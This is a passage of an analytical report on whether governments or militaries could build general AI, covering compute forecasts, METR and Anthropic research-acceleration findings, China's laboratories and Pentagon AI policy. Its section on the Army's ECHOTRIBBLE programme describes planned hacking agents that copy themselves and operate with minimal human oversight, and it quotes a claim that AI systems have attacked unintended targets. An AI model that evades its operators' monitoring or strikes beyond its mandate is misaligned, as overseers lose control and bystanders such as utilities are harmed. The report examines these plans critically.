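The computation used to train an AI model is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3, which came out two years later, took roughly 20 times as much.

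After this first stage, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, such as repairing a faulty program. A computer runs the program after each attempt, and the developers adjust the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction or a defence ministry plans a war.

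More computing power improves both stages. Epoch AI argued in *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, that investment, chips, data and electricity could all keep growing at their existing rates until 2030. It thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were nervous investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

### What current models can do

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can learn something unfamiliar. It puts the model into simple video games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the model has to experiment to find out what each action does. People can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

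The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The first score is more useful for comparing models. The gap suggests that a government that obtained a model's weights but not the developer's tools might get a noticeably weaker system. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

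METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

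The recent values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks and METR had few harder ones to test its limits. METR (2026) also acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but it does not account for the later gains.

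A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer scores them all, that none involves working with or competing against other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. He thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR itself lists most of these differences.

Its November 2026 update tried to deal with some of them by adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

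AI can perform extraordinarily well when a computer can check the result. In late November, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. If the result stands, it would be a greater achievement than most people expected from AI this decade, on the kind of problem that suits reinforcement learning.

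### AI that helps to build AI

A general model becomes easier to build if existing models can do some of the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate is not independent, because Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work.

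METR has since conducted an outside review, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks, and published its findings on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this estimate very uncertain too.

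The result calls for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. In Slack polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because the answers were casual. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it access to their models and credit to run them.

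The public also cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports him saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

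The acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. A state project without access to them would probably work more slowly than the leading companies, even with as many chips. It would also have to rediscover the methods that Anthropic removed from the report.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still have trouble planning experiments, and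 that work they present as finished may contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

These results are much lower than METR's chart might suggest. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October, eight months after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The two organisations measure different tasks in different ways, but the gap is large enough to matter. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also widening. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than the "AI 2027" scenario predicted.

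Another METR experiment supports some of this doubt. METR asked six models to improve a program for training a small language model, which volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. Each further 1% improvement had taken people about $2,500 worth of work. The models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two improved the program by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR did not test the newest models, and a program that experts have already optimised leaves little room for easy gains.

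Progress can be slower than "AI 2027" predicted and still be fast. OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Current models seem to be strong research assistants with patchy judgement, which is well beyond what JASON expected in 2017 but short of a system that could do most intellectual work unaided.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects an automated coder, an AI that could do all of a leading laboratory's programming, before 2030. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people, less than a year away. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports for Defense One that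 some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

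Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. An automated coder only has to write software, while the panel's AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine could meet the first standard years before the second. People also disagree about whether automated programming would quickly lead to AGI. Those who expect AGI soon think faster AI research will solve the remaining problems, including poor judgement. Sceptics think judgement will improve slowly because nobody can check it automatically.

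AI progress has recently been faster than some forecasts and slower than others. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Naam's data show the opposite error, overestimating progress. This evidence doesn't support a precise date for AGI, but it makes a confident claim that AGI is decades away hard to defend.

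Who could build AGI depends partly on how soon it arrives. If it is two or three years away, a government has little time to train staff or build data centres, and would almost certainly have to use a company's people, models and machines. If it is 25 years away, a state could build its own programme, and today's distribution of chips would be a poor guide to the outcome.

### Money and computers

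The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware published this count after their first-quarter results, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI data centres account for much of the growth.

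The US government's best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is far smaller than the four companies' spending plans. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The four companies planned to spend $5 billion about every two and a half days.

The Genesis Mission also has a different aim, which is to use AI for scientific research. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect its 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and large collections of government data. DeepLearning.AI's *White House Orders AI for Science* notes that the order brought no new money and relied on partners including Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. Researchers are to train models on scientific data, let AI propose experiments, and run those experiments in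 robotic laboratories. The Energy Department selected 278 projects in July, and the programme's challenges include rare childhood cancers, the electricity grid and the analysis of space telescope data.

A government-owned model that predicts how proteins fold is still a narrow system, not a general one. But some parts of the programme use agents that can carry out long sequences of work, and some have military purposes. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, plan to use agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components. The agency will also automate the testing of new materials for nuclear weapons. These projects adapt AI for delegated tasks, and the announcement doesn't describe any attempt to train a frontier model from scratch.

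Companies also lead in computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied about 500 machines and found that companies' share of total computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest publicly owned machine, El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had only about 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Governments used to own many of the world's most powerful computers because few other organisations needed them, but AI gave companies a commercial reason to build larger ones.

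The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and a secret government machine would be missing from it. But a machine the size of Colossus is hard to hide, partly because its owner has to buy the chips from very few suppliers. A secret programme could more easily rent commercial computers or run a commercial model inside a classified network.

Earlier surveys of AGI projects also found little military involvement. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) counted 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them in companies or universities. Few had military connections, mostly through research grants to American academics. Baum's 2020 survey with Fitzgerald and Boddy covered 72 projects and again found few military links. Both surveys relied on public information and counted small university groups alongside Google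 DeepMind, so they are better evidence of who openly said they wanted AGI than of who could build it. They also predate the AI spending of the past few years.

### How large a national project could be

The government could spend far more if it chose to. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 what would happen if the United States combined private computing resources in one project and spent as much of its national income on it as it had on the Apollo programme. They did not predict that this would happen or recommend it. Their first calculation goes as follows:

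1. At its peak, Apollo took about 0.8% of American GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project took half as large a share.
2. The government spends this amount each year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. Chips provide 30% more computing power per dollar each year. Altogether, this buys as much computing power as $780 billion would have bought in the first year.
3. Each of those dollars pays for 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, so the full system has a theoretical speed of about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
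4. A training run lasts 100 days and uses 40% of that speed, which gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using less precise numbers doubles the speed and brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁹.

In their second method, Berg and Ho project Nvidia's sales forward and assume that one project gets nearly all of the hardware in the United States. That project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a standard Nvidia chip), enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 and 500 times as much as Grok 3, the largest known run when they wrote.

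The system would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could secure that much power. Power companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027, and the plants for the project would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips. The 7.4-gigawatt estimate assumes 40% utilisation and rapid improvements in efficiency. Chips still use a lot of electricity while waiting for data, so the real requirement might be considerably higher.

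Much of the gain would come from combining existing computers. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give a national project four or five times the computing power of the largest company and bring progress forward by about a year. Private spending has since grown, and the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion is now about a third of what four companies planned to spend in 2026. Control over the companies' machines would therefore matter more than the new money.

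The project could fall short in several ways. A crisis over Taiwan might lead the government to start it and at the same time cut off the supply of chips. Developers also have to test their methods on smaller runs before they risk a very large one, and some of these tests must happen in sequence. Berg and Ho suggest that this helps explain why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. More computing power may also not be enough. DARPA found that faster computers did not make its land vehicle see properly. The estimate suggests only that a determined American government could obtain the machines.

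### Directing or taking over the laboratories

The mildest legal method is a contract. During the Second World War, the American government often paid for a factory and let a private company run it. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way, including Los Alamos, where the government owns the site and a contractor employs the scientists. The government could likewise build a secure data centre and hire OpenAI or Anthropic to operate it. This would need money from Congress but probably no new legal powers.

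The Defense Production Act goes further, because it requires suppliers to fill the government's priority orders first. Berg and Ho note that officials used the Act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, and think the government could use it to get power equipment for a national AI project. But placing a priority order does not give the government ownership of the company, and the Act is a much clearer basis for demanding computers than for telling a laboratory's researchers which experiments to do.

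Seizing a company without Congress's approval would be legally risky. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from interrupting production. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he had to give them back. President Wilson had a stronger legal basis when he took over the railways in 1917, because Congress had passed a law allowing it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI laboratories. The Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, which could be enormous for companies this valuable, although the government could take temporary control instead of buying them.

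Governments can also acquire part of a company by negotiation. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies the company already expected. A small stake does not give officials control of research, but the government has many other things AI companies want, such as defence contracts, export licences and permits for power stations. A company that depends on these may follow government direction even when the law does not require it to.

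Some parts of the work would be easier to keep secret than others. American law restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when a private citizen has worked it out independently. No equivalent law covers AI in general, and much of the basic method is already public. The government could classify new work that it paid for, but it could not make researchers forget what they already knew or force them to stay. If a few hundred experienced people resigned, the government might have the chips and the weights but nobody who knew how to train the next model.

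American law allows a state project, but an abrupt takeover would be difficult without help from Congress and the AI companies. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicted is more plausible than a military takeover of a laboratory, and it would leave many of the same people in charge of the technical work.

### China's laboratories and firms

China is the only other country with computing power on a scale comparable to that of the United States, and it is some way behind. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about 75% of global AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. American export controls have limited China's access to the best chips. Chinese companies have partly made up for this with efficient methods, and their leading models are now only months behind American ones on benchmarks, according to *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in the Hamiltonian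 Journal. The journal publishes students' work and the essay argues for a large American AGI programme, so its claims about China need some care.

As in the United States, companies train most of China's best-known models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company's eventual goal is superintelligence. These are private ambitions, but Chinese companies are much less free than their American competitors to refuse a request from the state.

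China also has state-backed laboratories that openly work on general AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He wants AI to learn from little data by acting in a simulated world, somewhat as a child does. His institute shows that the Chinese state is willing to pay for AGI research, but the institute has not produced the country's leading general models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, another public institution, trains large language models and studies their safety.

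The evidence on whether Beijing itself is pursuing AGI is mixed. The student essay says that China has pursued it through state policy since 2017, citing city development plans and a 2025 Jamestown Foundation article by Matthew Johnson that calls AGI central to Beijing's strategy. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese phrase can mean either a machine that matches people at most intellectual work or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot.

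China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, a much broader goal than AGI. More recent policy has emphasised practical uses. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 calls for the use of AI throughout industry, science and public services, and sets targets for how widely people use it. These policies fit the view of Ó hÉigeartaigh and of Rendall and colleagues that there is little public sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They do not rule out a secret project, or a change of policy if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was close to succeeding.

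In March 2025, officials announced a state investment fund of a trillion yuan ($138 billion) to support AI and other areas such as quantum technology and hydrogen energy. They expected local governments and private investors to provide much of the money. The essay overstates the fund's role by describing it as a twenty-year commitment to frontier AI. Even if all the money went to AI, it would average about $7 billion a year.

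If Beijing decided to build AGI, it would face fewer legal obstacles than Washington. A 2010 law on national defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian property, and the Communist Party has organisations inside many large companies. Combining several firms' chips could allow a much larger training run than any of them could manage alone. But advanced chips would still be scarce, and the researchers would still come mainly from the companies.

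Chinese firms have also made it easier for other governments to obtain a general model. Many publish their models' weights, so a defence ministry can download a model, train it further on secret data and run it on its own computers. This takes a small fraction of the hardware that the original training required, and the ministry does not need the developer's permission.

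## What armed forces and intelligence agencies ask for

The rules, plans and contracts that the Pentagon has made public show that in 2026 its officials still wanted obedient AI, but much of what they ordered was no longer narrow. People who doubt that military research will produce a self-directed system often say that armed forces want only narrow, obedient tools, and these documents support only part of that claim.

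### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons mainly by what the operator does, and pays little attention to how sophisticated the machine is. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three categories:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** attack only targets that a person has selected. Some guided missiles work this way, steering themselves towards a ship that the crew has chosen.
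- **Human-supervised autonomous weapons** select and attack targets themselves, but an operator watches and can stop them.
- **Fully autonomous weapons** select and attack targets without any further human action once somebody has switched them on.

American policy doesn't ban any of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a weaker standard than it may seem. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and judgement does not require manual control. An officer can meet the standard by studying an area, deciding that a weapon is suitable for use there and launching it, after which the weapon may choose its targets alone.

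Before troops receive a new autonomous weapon, it has to go through a long process, which U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out:

1. Three senior officials approve the project before formal development begins. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Testers check the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator what to do.
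3. Lawyers review whether the weapon complies with the law of war.
4. The service trains its operators and gives them clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.
5. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman approve the weapon again before troops receive it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

A large change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles, do not need the senior officials' approval. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defence authorisation act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suggest that the Pentagon should also tell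 Congress when it extends a waiver for longer than first expected.

So far, this fits the sceptics' argument well. A weapon that left its area to pursue something its commander never intended would fail the tests. But the directive covers only weapons, and armed forces mostly use general models for other things. It excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. The directive does not require the three officials to approve an agent that breaks into enemy computers or a model that drafts a battle plan.

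CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon in its own right. A program that combines sensor data, selects the targets and decides when to strike has made most of the decisions, whatever drone or missile then carries out the attack. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, by two authors at the National Defense University, also argues that the directive is too limited for current AI. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new restrictions.

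On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No replacement seems to have been published, so the 2023 version presumably still applies. Congress may also legislate. The House's draft of the next defence act would require the Pentagon to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force, and the Senate's draft is much more detailed.

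### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy that puts speed first. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a sentence Basumallik and colleagues quote. If "alignment" has its technical meaning, Hegseth was accepting some risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. But he may only have meant that Pentagon offices should stop waiting for one another to agree.

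Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* lists the strategy's seven priority projects:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Agents for managing battles and supporting decisions |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulations that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | A "transformation of deterrence", which the strategy barely explains |
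| GenAI.mil | Commercial language models for all staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Agents for office work |

Swarm Forge brings elite military units together with technology companies. The Pentagon gave no examples of uses, but Breaking Defense suggests one might be coordinating a defence against missiles and drones faster than people could. That would be a larger version of the missile defence systems ships already carry.

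Agent Network is a bigger departure. Its agents are supposed to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. Planning a campaign draws on geography, supplies, weather and guesses about what the enemy will do, so a system that does it well needs broad abilities. How much it would decide for itself depends on how the staff use it. If an officer asks for a plan to cut off an enemy's fuel, the staff might examine every target the agent proposes, in which case they are still making the decisions. But if they have ten minutes and approve the plan as a whole, the agent has in practice chosen most of the targets. The published description is too short to show which the Pentagon intends.

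GenAI.mil is the clearest evidence that the Pentagon wants general models. It opened in December 2025 to give about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors secure access to commercial language models. At first they could use it only for unclassified work, including sensitive material, but the strategy calls for models at every classification level. Most of this use is probably routine, as the name Enterprise Agents suggests, but it covers too many different jobs for a model designed for only one.

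Trump's June memorandum told the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon to change their purchasing rules within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The 2026 defence act tells intelligence officials to look for AI systems that one agency already uses and others could repurpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act also requires testing standards, including for accuracy, safety and lawfulness.

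The Pentagon still checks what it uses. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes its September rules for software development, which treat code written by AI as unverified. A person must approve any change AI makes to a function that affects safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. The Pentagon adopted these rules eight months after announcing that speed came first, even though they would slow programmers down.

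### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This led to a confrontation with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted every lawful use, but Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

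Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered current models too unreliable to be trusted with them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and that the law had not yet adapted to this.

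Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use. They objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do within the law. A commander cannot pause an operation to ask a supplier whether its terms of service cover a new situation, and elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight.

At the end of February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for spying or sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered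 the case.

Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that by the end of April the White House was looking for a way round the designation, partly so that more of the government could use Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. But the government has since written its side of the argument into policy. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, the June memorandum requires contracts to prevent companies from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Officials must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

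The dispute counts against one part of the sceptics' argument, the claim that the military refuses unreliable products. The supplier warned that its product was not reliable enough for a particular use, and the Pentagon objected to the restriction. The Pentagon could fairly reply that it never disputed the warning and only wanted to decide for itself, but that leaves its own testers and lawyers as the main safeguard.

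An army cannot depend on software that a company might switch off during a battle. But the ban on disabling systems also means that a company would need the government's permission to disable a model already in use, even if it discovered a dangerous fault in it.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's safeguards in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten projects.

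Several of the ten are narrow tools of the kind the sceptics have in mind. AiF, a Russian newspaper, describes sensors that would help the army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle find and track enemy drones, software that searches satellite images for military sites, and a Space Force system meant to tell disguised weapons from ordinary debris. Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, a system that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together.

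Other projects are broader. Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building a system of agents that uses a language model to bring information from many sources into one interface. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions when supplies are short and they have lost contact with headquarters. The agents' advice would be most useful to units that are cut off in this way, when nobody senior could check it.

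The survey covered ten projects out of 378, too few to support a percentage for the whole department. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which is a good sign, since every military system has some. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements did not match those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not have addressed these points yet.

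In February 2026 the office responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the others. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still had no charter, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials blamed other work, including writing guidance on generative AI.

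The Pentagon's principles and directives would exclude most badly behaved systems if it applied them fully. It will probably apply them unevenly, because three staff have to support hundreds of projects.

### A cyber agent for the Army

The request closest to the fears in this debate came from Army Cyber Command, which carries out the Army's defensive and offensive hacking. It wants an agent that can move through computer networks by itself, find its targets and disable them. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, revealed the details in The Intercept on 19 October, based on documents the Army had given to possible contractors. The programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, is mainly for attack. The agents would be able to copy themselves to other devices and would report back as little as possible. Operators could tell them beforehand what to attack and where.

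The defence nonprofit that runs the programme with the Army says on its website that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The organisers chose one of 65 company proposals on 8 October (Stanciuc, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, 2026). Slides from a June event listed a prototype for about 23 November, six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic, since the organisers had not yet written the contract in October. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) could not establish whether any working tool existed.

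David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, criticised the plan, telling Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems had already attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would probably oppose most military uses of agents.

The other critics raised narrower problems. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company. He expects that an agent might well reach its target, but worries about the damage it could do on the way. If an enemy had hidden its equipment inside an American water company's network, for example, the agent might damage the water supply. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, compared the agents with 19-year-old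 marines, whom armies trust with loaded weapons partly because they know enough about the world to recognise an action as a bad idea even when no order forbids it. He does not think current public AI has that knowledge.

Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, but a week earlier its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, had described a more cautious approach. The command began developing agents for a few jobs in April and has since planned a whole defensive team of them. People check the agents' work daily and retrain them when necessary. Eubank said all of this work still had "a human in the loop", and that the command would let agents do more by themselves as they proved they could, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

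Both accounts can be true, because Eubank was describing agents already working on the Army's networks and ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan for the future. His method is sensible for defensive work, where staff can see what an agent did and undo it. It is much harder to apply to an agent that avoids contact with its operators while inside an enemy's network. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not require senior officials to approve ECHOTRIBBLE or testers to show that the agent would break off an attack it could not complete as intended. Other rules on cyber operations, including the law of war, still apply.

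### Congress asks for a plan for AGI

In December 2025 Congress required the Pentagon to prepare for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AGI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) creates a committee under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members include the second-ranking officers of most of the armed services. They have to:

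- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems
- forecast how current technologies, including frontier models and agents, might lead to AGI
- assess whether rivals are pursuing AGI and find ways to defend against it
- study how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and commanders
- set out safeguards, including ways for people to override the AI, and estimate the money, staff and computing equipment needed

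Eight years earlier, JASON had described AGI as a small research area that deserved modest funding. Congress now treats it as something commanders may have to use. The law covers adopting AGI and defending against it but does not require the Pentagon to build it, which fits the view that the armed forces would get such a system from a company. The section defines "artificial intelligence" but not AGI, so the committee will also have to decide what counts as AGI. Congress asks for safeguards that keep human decision-making only "to the extent practical", which is a loose standard.

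The Pentagon had to set up the committee, which must meet at least every three months, by 1 April 2026. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the plans. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, but it may still have been set up, because the law does not require an announcement. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. If it meets only as often as the law requires, it might hold three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

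Section 1533 of the same act requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. By then companies will have released many newer models. The assessment requirement also covers only major systems with at least 500 users a year, and it excludes those still purely for research or testing. An experimental agent with a few dozen users could therefore be the most powerful system in the department and still be exempt.

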